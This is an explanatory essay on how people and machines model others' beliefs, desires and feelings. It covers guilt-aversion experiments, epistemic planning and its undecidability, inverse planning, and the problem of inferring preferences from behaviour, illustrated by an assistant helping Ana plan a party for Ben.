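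In the trust game, this can reverse the effect of Ana's expectations. Suppose that if she had not trusted Ben, each would have received 5. Sharing counts as a kindness of 5 to her and keeping as −5. If Ana expects 8, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will share, so she expects him to end up with 10.8. The midpoint between 5 and 10.8 is 7.9, which makes her kindness 2.9. If she expects only 2, the same calculation gives 4.1. With a reciprocity weight of 0.1, Ben's utilities are:

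| What Ana expects | Ben keeps | Ben shares | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.55 | 11.45 | Keep |
| 2 | 11.95 | 12.05 | Share |

Ben shares when Ana expects a lot if he is motivated by guilt, but when she expects little if he is motivated by reciprocity. If Ana trusted him while expecting only 2, she gave up a safe 5 for his benefit, which gives him a reason to reciprocate.

If kindness is measured against a simple midpoint, and Ana could also have set off a bomb that cost each of them 100, almost anything else she did would look kind. Economists therefore leave out options that hurt everyone, though they disagree about exactly how.

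A person with image concerns cares what someone else will think of them afterwards. In a simple version, Ben's payoff is his money plus θ times the probability an observer assigns to his having behaved well, minus the probability the observer assigns to his having behaved badly. Another version uses the observer's estimate of a trait such as ability, which fits the job candidate who wants interviewers to think her capable.

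Caring about blame can lead to different behaviour from caring about letting someone down. Suppose that Ana can't see whether Ben shares, and that even when he does, an unlucky die roll leaves her with nothing one time in six. If she is certain that he will share, she will attribute a payoff of zero to bad luck. Ben can then keep the money without being blamed, so a dislike of blame won't make him share, however strong it is, but enough simple guilt will.

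Some of the best evidence for image concerns comes from an experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. People rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, except that a six paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, each number would have made up about 16.7% of reports, but 35% of people reported a five, the best-paid number, and 25% reported a four. Someone who cared only about money would always have reported a five. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model in which people dislike being thought cheats, which leads some of them to tell smaller, less suspicious lies. The model also predicts that partial lies should disappear if the observer can see the real roll. Gneezy and colleagues ran that version and found that behaviour moved towards either honesty or the most profitable lie. The money was the same, so this result is hard to explain without considering what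 the observer believes.

Psychological game theory assumes that players have definite expectations and that the modeller has chosen the right emotion. Most models measure disappointment or kindness in money, although Ben might care much more about how Ana's evening goes than about her money. The 1989 theory also required everyone's initial beliefs about one another to be correct in equilibrium. Later versions drop this requirement and let players revise their beliefs as the game goes on.

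### Do people act on what others expect?

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published an influential test of guilt in 2006, using the trust game with the hidden die roll. Player A could choose Out, which gave both players $5, or In, which left the decision to player B. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times in six. They asked A players to guess what share of B players would roll, and asked B players to guess what the A players had guessed.

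In the treatment without messages between the players, B players who rolled thought on average that A players expected 54.2% of B players to roll, while those who kept the money thought A players expected 39.6%. Guilt could explain this difference, but so could false consensus, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. B players who plan to roll for some other reason may believe that most people would roll, and therefore that A players expect it. In that case, their choice would cause their second-order belief.

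Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (working paper 2007, published 2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, separated the two explanations by telling players what their partners actually expected. They first asked the partners to guess how people would behave, and paid them for accuracy. They did not tell the partners that the other player would see the guess, because partners who knew this could have exaggerated to get more money.

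Three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway tested whether guilt drives generosity. If it did, players whose partners expected more should have given more. In the first experiment, one student divided 120 kronor with another. In the second, a student could send 50 kroner to a partner, who received five times as much and decided how much to return. The third repeated the game with the die.

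| Decision | Pairs | Correlation between the partner's expectation and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 120 kronor | 84 | −0.075 |
| Returning money to an investor | 88 | 0.085 |
| Rolling the die or keeping the money | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differed significantly from zero. In the third experiment, players who rolled had learned of slightly lower expectations than those who kept the money, 41.6% against 45.7%. The samples were large enough to provide strong evidence against a large average effect, but the experiments could have missed a modest one. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also worry that players who learned that the experimenters had withheld information from their partners might have wondered what else was being hidden.

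An average near zero can also hide people who respond in opposite ways. *Public goods games and psychological utility* (Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi, 2016) describes an experiment by Khalmetski and colleagues in which each player decided how much to give at several levels of the recipient's expectations. There was again no overall correlation between giving and expectations. But among the players who responded significantly to expectations, about 70% gave more when the recipient expected more, as guilt would lead them to do. The other 30% or so gave more when the recipient expected less, as if they enjoyed exceeding expectations.

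Dhami and colleagues then used a game in which two players contribute to a common pot that benefits both. In this game, guilt was the more important motive for 95% of the players with significant results, and higher expectations went with larger contributions overall. Dhami and colleagues think that games in which only one person acts may be a poor guide to other situations. However, a partner who expects a large contribution may also be planning to make one, so players who respond to that expectation may be matching what they think the partner will do rather than acting out of guilt.

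In *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs* (2019), Bellemare and Sebald studied guilt and reciprocity without relying on stated beliefs. They ran an online experiment in Denmark with 2,155 participants. In three games, player B could give up 60 to raise A's payoff from 30 to 60, 90 or 120. In another 200 games, B's choice made no difference to A, so neither guilt nor reciprocity could influence it. These games showed how much people's choices vary for other reasons. By combining the two sets, they could calculate which weights on guilt or reciprocity fitted the choices, whatever B believed.

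The possible weights on reciprocity fell in a narrow range and pointed to a significant effect. Those on guilt were implausibly high, which suggests that guilt explained behaviour in these games poorly. When Bellemare and Sebald repeated the analysis with players' stated beliefs, the estimates generally fell within the same ranges, so they concluded that false consensus had affected these beliefs weakly, if at all. False consensus may therefore explain the 2006 result without being a problem in every study.

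Researchers also disagree about whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing someone or because they dislike breaking their word. To tell these motives apart, Christoph Vanberg sometimes gave players a new partner after they had made a promise. The new partner had also received a promise, but from someone else, and did not know about the switch. Vanberg found evidence that people want to keep their own word, though later studies have found evidence for each motive.

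These experiments show that some people respond to what others expect, but they do not provide a single guilt weight that Ana's assistant could assume for everyone. Telling Ben that Ana is counting on him might make him more or less generous, or have no effect.

### Writing a goal as a logical formula

Psychological game theory describes how much people care about beliefs. Epistemic planning is a branch of AI research about how to bring beliefs or knowledge about. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, uses the example of a father who has to collect a birthday present from the post office without his daughter finding out. He wants the following formula to be true:

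At(Father, Home) ∧ Has(Father, Present) ∧ Wrapped(Present) ∧ ¬K_Daughter Has(Father, Present)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and K_Daughter means "the daughter knows that". A planning program searches for a series of actions that makes the whole formula true. If the daughter is at home, the father has to wrap the present at the post office, because she would see him wrapping it in the house.

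To check such a formula, the program needs a model of what each person can rule out. The model contains a set of possible worlds, with links between worlds that a person can't tell apart. A person knows something if it is true in every world they can't tell apart from the real one. Actions are modeled similarly, as sets of possible events, and some people may be unable to tell which event took place.

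Suppose the party starts at eight, and Ana wants Ben to know this and also wants to know that he does. If p stands for "the party starts at eight", her goal is K_Ben p ∧ K_Ana K_Ben p. She sends him a message that might get lost, but it arrives, so Ben now knows p. The second half of her goal is still false, because Ana cannot distinguish the real world from one in which the message got lost and Ben is unsure of the time. If Ben answers and she reads the answer, she can rule out that world, and her whole goal is met. If she had also wanted Ben to know that she had read his answer, she would have needed another step.

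The same methods can help a program decide what to tell people. In another of Bolander's examples, the father phones a post office employee and says he wants the present. She knows that it is at the other post office, that he doesn't know this, and that he can't collect the present until he does, so she tells him where it is without waiting for him to ask.

Formulas of this kind express some goals well and others badly. If the daughter is 95% sure that there is a present, she does not know it, so the father's plan counts as a success even though he has almost spoiled the surprise. The formula also can't represent a compromise, such as accepting a small risk of discovery to save an hour's driving. It is also of little use for goals about feelings. A logician can add "Ben is happy" as a basic fact that is true in some worlds and false in others, but someone else has to work out which actions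 make it true.

### Why no program can solve every such problem

In ordinary planning, a program can in principle always find out whether a plan exists. If 20 facts can each be true or false, the world has at most 2^20 states, about a million, and the program can examine them all. Epistemic planning has no such limit, because each action pairs the existing possible worlds with the events that might have happened, so the model can keep growing. Ana can be unsure what Ben knows, Ben can be unsure whether she is unsure, and so on.

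A program can try every plan with one action, then every plan with two, and so on. This search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. *To Be Announced* (2020) traces the difficulty to the unlimited repetition of actions rather than to the starting state or the goal formula.

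*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the problem remains undecidable even under tight restrictions. The proof uses a puzzle by the logician Emil Post. The player gets a set of tiles, each with one string of 0s and 1s on the top and another on the bottom. Using each tile as often as they like, the player has to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. For example, a tile with 0 above 01 followed by a tile with 11 above 1 gives 011 on both lines. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

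Achilleos turns each puzzle into a planning problem. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a tile by extending two chains of possible worlds, one for the top line and one for the bottom. In the second stage, each action removes the last symbol from both chains if the two symbols match. A plan reaches the goal only if it removes all the symbols, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Since no program can solve every one of Post's puzzles, no program can solve every planning problem of this kind.

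The proof uses only actions that change what people know, not physical facts. The conditions for an action can mention what someone knows, but not what they know about another person's knowledge. The result holds for any common logic of knowledge as long as there are at least two people. With one person, the problem becomes decidable if they always know what they don't know.

Planning for several people becomes decidable if the conditions and physical effects of actions depend only on physical facts, but the computation can still be enormous. For a goal with n layers of knowledge, Bolander's upper limit on running time is a tower of n + 1 exponentials, so Ana's two-layer goal has a tower of three. If actions also don't change any physical facts, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, about as hard as ordinary planning. Limiting actions to simple public and private announcements makes it easier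 still. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) instead restricts the logic of knowledge by adding axioms that limit how people can reason about one another.

The restriction to physical conditions rules out some ordinary actions, such as answering a question sincerely. In Bolander's model of a sincere answer, the post office employee says yes only if she knows that the present is there, so the condition is about her knowledge. Ben's reply to Ana has the same kind of condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover planners that can ask questions and rely on honest answers.

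Undecidability means that no program can solve every case, but many individual cases are easy. Ana's assistant could consider only plans with at most ten steps, so that it has a finite number to search. With 20 actions available at each step, there are about ten trillion ten-step plans, but a good program would not need to check most of them. If it found nothing, Ana would know that no plan of ten steps or fewer works, though a longer one might.

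## How can a machine work out what someone believes and wants?

The formulas for guilt and the programs that plan what to tell people both need facts about people's minds as input. Ana's assistant has to infer those facts mostly from behaviour, because that is most of what it can observe.

The best-developed method is inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a theory of how people understand one another's actions. A planner turns beliefs and desires into actions. An observer who has a model of the planner can work backwards using Bayes' rule:

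P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable each combination of belief and desire seemed before the action was observed. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if that combination were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination and then scales the results to add up to 1.

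The likelihood comes from the planner. If the observer assumed a perfect planner, one careless action would rule out the truth for good. Researchers therefore usually assume a noisily rational planner, which tends to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones:

P(action | belief, desire) ∝ exp(β × the action's expected utility, given the belief and desire)

When β is 0, the planner acts at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. For a series of actions, the observer multiplies their likelihoods. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version in which a step becomes less probable as the lowest cost of any plan starting with that step rises.

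### Ben and the tin of anchovies

An example from de Font-Reaulx illustrates why an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the tin contains tuna.

Suppose the shelf holds tuna, anchovies and sardines. Before Ben reaches out, Ana's assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to his wanting tuna and 0.2 to his wanting anchovies. He takes the tin he thinks he wants with probability 0.9, and each of the other two with probability 0.05. If that tin is worth 1 to him and the others 0, β is about 2.9.

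An assistant that assumes Ben reads labels correctly compares 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for tuna with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for anchovies. It concludes that he wants tuna with probability 0.04 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.18. But suppose Ben mixes up the tuna and the anchovies one time in ten. There are then four combinations to consider:

| Ben wants | He reads the labels | Prior | Chance he takes anchovies | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
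|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | Correctly | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| Tuna | Wrongly | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.27 |
| Anchovies | Correctly | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.60 |
| Anchovies | Wrongly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | under 0.01 |

The probability that Ben wants tuna is now about 0.40, more than twice the earlier figure. The probability that he has misread the labels has also risen, from 0.10 to 0.27. Ana's assistant has a good reason to ask Ben about the tin before he pays.

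Watching Ben for longer does not always help. If he takes anchovies again the following week, and each misreading is independent of the last, the probability that he wants tuna drops to 0.10. But if he has a settled mistake, such as thinking that the blue tins are tuna, the second purchase lowers the probability only to about 0.31, and further purchases don't change it. The assistant would learn more from seeing his reaction when he opened a tin.

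### The food-truck experiments

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They made short animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, who walks across a campus looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

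People who watch this conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck would be round the corner. No Mexican truck ever appears, so they can't have reached this answer by noting which truck he walked towards.

In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs. He then plans his actions rationally but with some random error, and each step carries a small penalty. The researchers compared the model's inferences with ratings from 16 people, across 73 scenarios, of how much the student wanted each truck and what he had at first believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, viewers knew which food the searcher preferred but could not see where the three food carts were, and had to work out the carts' positions from the path he took.

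Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. In the first, the student always knew where the trucks were. In the second, he did not mind how far he walked. The third used only cues from his movements, such as which truck he was approaching, and left out his mental states. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
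|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at inferring desires, as it did with the tin. The movement cues matched people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, which weakens the case for inverse planning in judgments about belief. But the cues needed 10 separately fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second, while the full model used the same principles in both.

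These correlations measure agreement with people, and people might be wrong. The triangle had no real desires, so there was no correct answer to compare their judgements with. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's path did not fit their assumption that he was rational. That is reasonable in a study of how people understand sensible behaviour, but an assistant has to interpret Ben's behaviour even when it is odd.

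The method applies beyond the lunch example. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that people use similar reasoning to judge how close two people are. But in each case, researchers have to list the possible beliefs and desires in advance and write down how the world works, which nobody could do for everything Ben might believe or want at a party.

### Learning the model from examples

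One alternative is to let a neural network learn how agents behave. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues did this with a network called ToMnet, trained on the behaviour of simple artificial agents that moved around a grid and collected coloured objects. One part of the network summarised what an agent had done in earlier episodes, another summarised what it had done so far in the current episode, and a third predicted what it would do next.

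The researchers then gave ToMnet a version of the Sally and Anne test. An agent saw its favourite object and walked away to reach something else, and sometimes the objects swapped places while it was too far away to notice. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including the swap, but it correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the old location, even if no objects had swapped places during its training. Its predictions were less precise about how far each agent could see, and slightly overestimated how much distant changes affected agents.

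ToMnet had learned to predict actions based on false beliefs, but it had no output for the beliefs themselves. To add one, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the artificial agents to report where they thought the objects were, then trained ToMnet on those reports. The researchers did not expect this method to scale, partly because no one has comparable records of what people believe.

Later work has the same difficulty. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with separate outputs for beliefs and desires, and trained it on simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places. A user can edit either output. For example, if the user marks a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network becomes less likely to predict that the pedestrian is going there. This matters to Ana, who wants to know what Ben would do if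 he believed something else.

Halfway through a walk, the network named the right destination 36% of the time, against 35% for an inverse planner that used the pedestrian's past visits. By the end, the inverse planner was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. The network was poor at finding false beliefs. It scored 33% on a measure that combines the share of its "believed closed" labels that were correct with the share of places believed closed that it found. Removing its belief output changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. Doering and colleagues could train and check the belief output only because their simulator recorded what each pedestrian believed, and they do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough.

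Language models offer another way to avoid writing everything down. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to suggest 20 hypotheses about what a diner likes and to estimate how likely each of the diner's moves was under each hypothesis. Their system then combined the estimates using Bayes' rule.

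The diner starts where only a Chinese restaurant is visible. He walks far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is open. The best explanation is that he prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined system gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. With two other prompting methods, the probability that he liked Chinese food best increased, apparently because he ate it.

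When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, the combined system lowered the probability of the same ranking to 0.3%. The gap between the methods might be much smaller with current models. But the experiment shows that a language model can supply the hypotheses that researchers used to write by hand. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes later systems that also choose which mental states to model for a given question.

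### What someone has been told

The student's beliefs change when he looks round the corner, but Ben's beliefs about Saturday depend much more on what people have told him. If Ana says they are having a quiet dinner and his brother lets slip that twenty people are coming, the assistant has to work out which of them Ben believes.

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, try to derive a person's beliefs from a history of what the person learned, from whom, in what order and how credible each source was. In their main example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". With only the label to go on, she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts has already told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, she should believe the friend.

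An observer using this method generates possible accounts of Sam's beliefs and scores each one from 0 to 1 on how well it fits her history and behaviour. Once its overall confidence is high enough, the observer stops searching and adopts the account that fits best. If every account fits badly, the observer rejects them all and gives less weight in future to the relationships those accounts relied on. The method also distinguishes a false belief from no belief. If Sam has never come across the bag, she has no belief about what it holds, so she doesn't wrongly think it holds chocolate.

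Gurney and Marsella argue that earlier Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given, though the 2017 food-truck model infers what the student believed from where he walked. But that model can't represent a trusted friend contradicting a label, so their proposal does add something new.

So far, there is little evidence for the theory. Gurney and Marsella collected no data from people. They ran a simulation to check that their definitions work together, and it gave the right answer about Sam as long as it included either her trust in her friend or the friend's advice to ignore the label. With neither, it gave the wrong answer, that she believed the label. The simulation left out the order in which Sam learned things, so it did not test that part of the theory.

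Gurney and Marsella's example formula for confidence multiplies together each account's shortfall from a perfect fit of 1, then subtracts the product from 1. Two rival accounts that each score 0.7 therefore produce a confidence of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which is above the 0.90 at which the simulation stops searching. They explain that this number measures confidence that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen account is right. An assistant that confused the two could be very sure of one explanation when another fit equally well.

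### Minds as programs

Sometimes an observer doesn't need to work out what someone believes or wants. For example, drivers who see someone step onto a crossing don't need to know where that person is going or why. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this idea. Its system, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs that could have produced a person's observed behaviour. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they match that behaviour, with a preference for shorter ones.

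To test ROTE on people, the researchers asked 10 participants to act out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks. Another 25 participants watched the start of a recording and predicted the next moves. ROTE was about as accurate as these participants overall. It was more accurate on some repetitive routines, but people were much better at predicting goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE also predicted behaviour better than a system that combined language models with inverse planning, and its programs often still worked when the same agent moved to a new grid.

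Jha and colleagues point out that ROTE predicts only actions. They suggest this may amount to inferring beliefs if beliefs are just dispositions to act, but leave the question to further research. Ana needs more than prediction. A program might correctly predict that Ben will come to every party, stay until half past ten and thank her warmly, without representing whether he enjoys them.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

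*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that a preference for simplicity, like ROTE's preference for short programs, is not enough to infer desires. On this argument, an assistant could not work out what Ben wants by choosing the simplest combination of goals and habits of reasoning that would produce his behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains the person if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

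Even then, any reward function can explain the behaviour. A planner that ignores its input and always produces π gives p(R) = π for every R, whether R stands for wanting tuna, wanting anchovies or wanting to be miserable. The table compares a sensible explanation of Ben's behaviour with four others that fit it equally well.

| Pair | What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Tuna, good company and so on | Fairly well, but he sometimes misreads labels |
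| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | He does what he does, whatever he wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what he does at each moment | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly what he does at each moment | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| (−p, −R) | The opposite of everything in the sensible account | He pursues the opposite of whatever he wants |

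The reversed pair in the last row works because its two minus signs cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), meaning that it does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. Given −R, it therefore does what p would do with R.

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out these odd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that explains Ben generates his policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Suppose the shortest program for Ben's policy is a million characters long. The pairs in the three middle rows need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

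The sensible pair is probably longer, because it specifies which of Ben's actions are mistakes, and the policy does not. The reversed pair only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about the same length. A preference for short explanations therefore tends to favour the three degenerate pairs over the sensible one, and can hardly distinguish the sensible pair from the reversed one.

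This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem that any reward function can fit the observed behavior. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

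Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't reveal everything about a reward function. Doubling all of Ben's rewards, for example, would not change what he does, but it would also make no difference to anyone helping him. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees him in enough different situations. The ambiguity between wants and mistakes remains however much the observer sees, and it can do great harm. An assistant that adopted the reversed pair would predict Ben's behaviour perfectly but try to give him whatever he least wanted.

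*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with a pair of physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one to make predictions. With preferences, the choice matters because the assistant will act on them.

Inverse planning avoids the problem by assuming a planner. In the tin example, the assistant assumed that Ben usually picks the tin he thinks he wants. If it had assumed he usually picks the one he wants least, it would have taken the same purchase as evidence that he dislikes anchovies. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is.

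A very weak assumption rules out some of the odd explanations. For instance, if people are better than chance at getting what they want, then Ben isn't pursuing the opposite of his desires. But the assumption still allows the explanation that Ben always wants to do exactly what he does. In that case he never makes a mistake, so the assistant would let him buy the anchovies. To do better, the assistant needs to know a good deal about the mistakes people make.

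### Where the assumption could come from

People make such judgments about one another all the time, and they often agree. If Ben picks up the anchovies and says "ugh, wrong one", observers will conclude that he made a mistake, not that he loves anchovies and is lying. Armstrong infers that people share a set of assumptions about how wants, beliefs and mistakes fit together. In a later research agenda, he concluded that an AI system needs this human theory of mind before it can infer what people want from their behavior. Because people use it without being able to explain it, he expected that giving it to a machine would be very hard and would have to be done deliberately.

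A reader of the agenda replied that the same argument once seemed to apply to pictures of cats. People recognise cats instantly and can't explain how, but engineers did not have to write down the rules. General learning methods worked better than methods designed specifically for cats. Armstrong said he was willing to believe that similar methods would work for theory of mind, provided the training data contained it.

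That condition matters, and it is compatible with the theorem. A cat classifier learns people's idea of a cat from photographs they have labelled. In the same way, a system could learn from the countless descriptions people give of one another's behaviour, such as "he grabbed the wrong tin" or "she only said that to be polite". These descriptions supply the assumption that behaviour alone doesn't provide. So the reader was probably right that nobody has to write the assumption down, though it still has to come from somewhere, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued. This doesn't show how much of it language models have already learned.

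A system that treats descriptions as just more behaviour could still misread them. Armstrong imagines an alien who studies humans and decides they are sincere when they speak with strong emotion in public, and insincere when they speak calmly in private. She notices that people praise the powerful in public and mock them behind their backs. Since they also obey the powerful, she takes the praise to be what they really think. If someone calmly explains her mistake to her in private, she takes the explanation to be insincere.

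Some readers found the alien too sure of herself. One suggested that she could test her theory by finding facts that people have a motive to lie about, then checking whether their public or private statements were more often true. This would show her when people are honest about facts, but it would help less with preferences, because she has no independent record of what people really want.

Another reader asked whether a complete simulation of someone's brain would be enough to work out what that person wants. People know what they want, the reader argued, so the brain must contain that information. Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation of a system, and that even a perfect simulation does not include that interpretation. He did think that seeing inside the brain would make the task easier, because researchers could label some of its parts, for example as pleasure centres,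 and would probably need fewer labels overall.

Even a perfect copy of human theory of mind would leave some questions open. People have contradictory preferences that change and that others can manipulate. Armstrong also thinks these preferences are underdefined in the strange situations that powerful AI systems could create. If Ben's friends can't agree on whether he really wants something, a machine that has learned to judge as they do will not settle the question either.

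### Inferring values from other values

Even an assistant with a good model of how people plan will see Ben choose among only a tiny fraction of the things he cares about. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest the "value generalisation problem". It becomes more serious as a system becomes more powerful. A music service only has to predict which songs someone will like, and it can do this by comparing that person with millions of other listeners. A system that could affect almost anything would need to know how people value outcomes that have never happened, for which there are no past choices to compare.

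His answer is to work from one value to another through links like the one between Miriam's vaccine and avoiding flu. He turns his account of value into a formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here V(o) is the total value that a person places on an outcome o, and r(o) is what it is worth to them in itself. Each x is another outcome that o might affect, and its impact term is the difference that o makes:

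Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | do(o)) + V(not x) × P(not x | do(o))] − [V(x) × P(x | do(not o)) + V(not x) × P(not x | do(not o))]

The probabilities are the person's own, even if they are mistaken, and "do" means the same as in Wentworth's formula. For example, if Miriam thinks that vaccinated people also tend to wash their hands more, the benefits of clean hands do not count in favour of the vaccine.

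Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes the vaccine lowers her chance of flu from 10% to 4%. The vaccine's impact is then (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6. If the injection is worth −1 to her because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 5 in total. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and the total −1, so she would not get vaccinated.

The assistant can now predict a choice it has never seen. If a painless nasal spray gives the same protection, it should be worth 6 to Miriam, so she should prefer it to the injection. De Font-Reaulx thinks the same reasoning works for unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody has revealed a preference about them, but they would destroy things people are already known to care about.

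Reasoning in the other direction, from actions to beliefs and wants, is less certain. When Miriam gets her injection, the assistant learns only that its total value to her is above zero. She may want to avoid flu or to please her employer. To find out, the assistant could watch what she does when her beliefs change. If she hears that this year's vaccine does not work and cancels her appointment, she probably wanted the injection for protection. If she goes anyway, she probably had another reason.

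These inferences assume that Miriam chooses sensible means to her ends, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to them. The argument works better as a proposal about which assumption to make. It also makes that assumption more useful, because an assistant can use it to infer many values that Miriam's behaviour has never revealed.

### Values that people hold for their own sake

Instrumental reasoning has to end at something a person wants or dislikes for no further reason. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If Hume then asks why he hates pain, the man can't give a reason. His dislike of pain belongs in r, and the formula gives no way to find r.

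For some values this hardly matters. Almost everyone dislikes pain and wants to stay alive, so an assistant can start with those values and work out that people do not want scorpions in their bedrooms. The value generalisation problem would be nearly solved if everything people cared about came down to a short list of such values, but de Font-Reaulx does not show that the list is short. His examples of things people value include free speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring a goal. He argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, but his evidence mainly shows that many values depend on others. He also finds it empirically implausible that pleasure and pain are the basis of all other values.

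An assistant can still make reasonable guesses about what someone values for its own sake. If Ana cares about several of her friends whether or not they can do anything for her, she probably cares about a new friend in the same way. But the assistant is inferring from similarity, as the music service does, and its guesses become less reliable in less familiar cases.

Ana's main goal is hard to classify in this way. She may want Ben to be happy for his own sake, or because a cheerful Ben is better company and makes her look like a good host. She could place the same total value on his happiness in both cases, and do the same things for the party. To tell the two apart, the assistant would need to see what she does for Ben when his happiness doesn't benefit her.

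## How can a goal about another mind be inferred from behaviour?

An assistant can make sense of Ana's karaoke booking only if it models what she believes about Ben. To find out how much she cares about him, it must also estimate how much weight she gives to Ben as she imagines him.

### A model inside a model

Ana's utility for an action a could be written as:

U(a) = own(a) + w_F × E[Ben's feelings | a] + w_W × E[Ben's wants met | a] + w_O × E[Ben's opinion of Ana | a]

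Here own(a) is the action's benefits to Ana herself minus its downsides for her. The averages E use Ana's beliefs about Ben, not the assistant's. The three weights measure how much she cares about his feelings, his wants and what he thinks of her, and any of them can be negative.

The assistant can use Bayes' rule, as it does for beliefs and desires, but each hypothesis now pairs a set of weights with a set of beliefs about Ben:

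P(weights, beliefs about Ben | action) ∝ P(action | weights, beliefs about Ben) × P(weights, beliefs about Ben)

Suppose Ana books the karaoke machine. Before seeing this, the assistant gave even odds that she cares about Ben's evening. If she cares, the probability that she books it is 0.9 when she believes Ben loves karaoke and 0.1 when she believes he dreads it. If she doesn't care, the probability is 0.3 either way, because she quite likes singing.

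| What the assistant assumes Ana believes | Probability that she cares about Ben's evening |
|---|---|
| Ben loves karaoke | 0.75 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.63 |
| Ben dreads karaoke | 0.25 |

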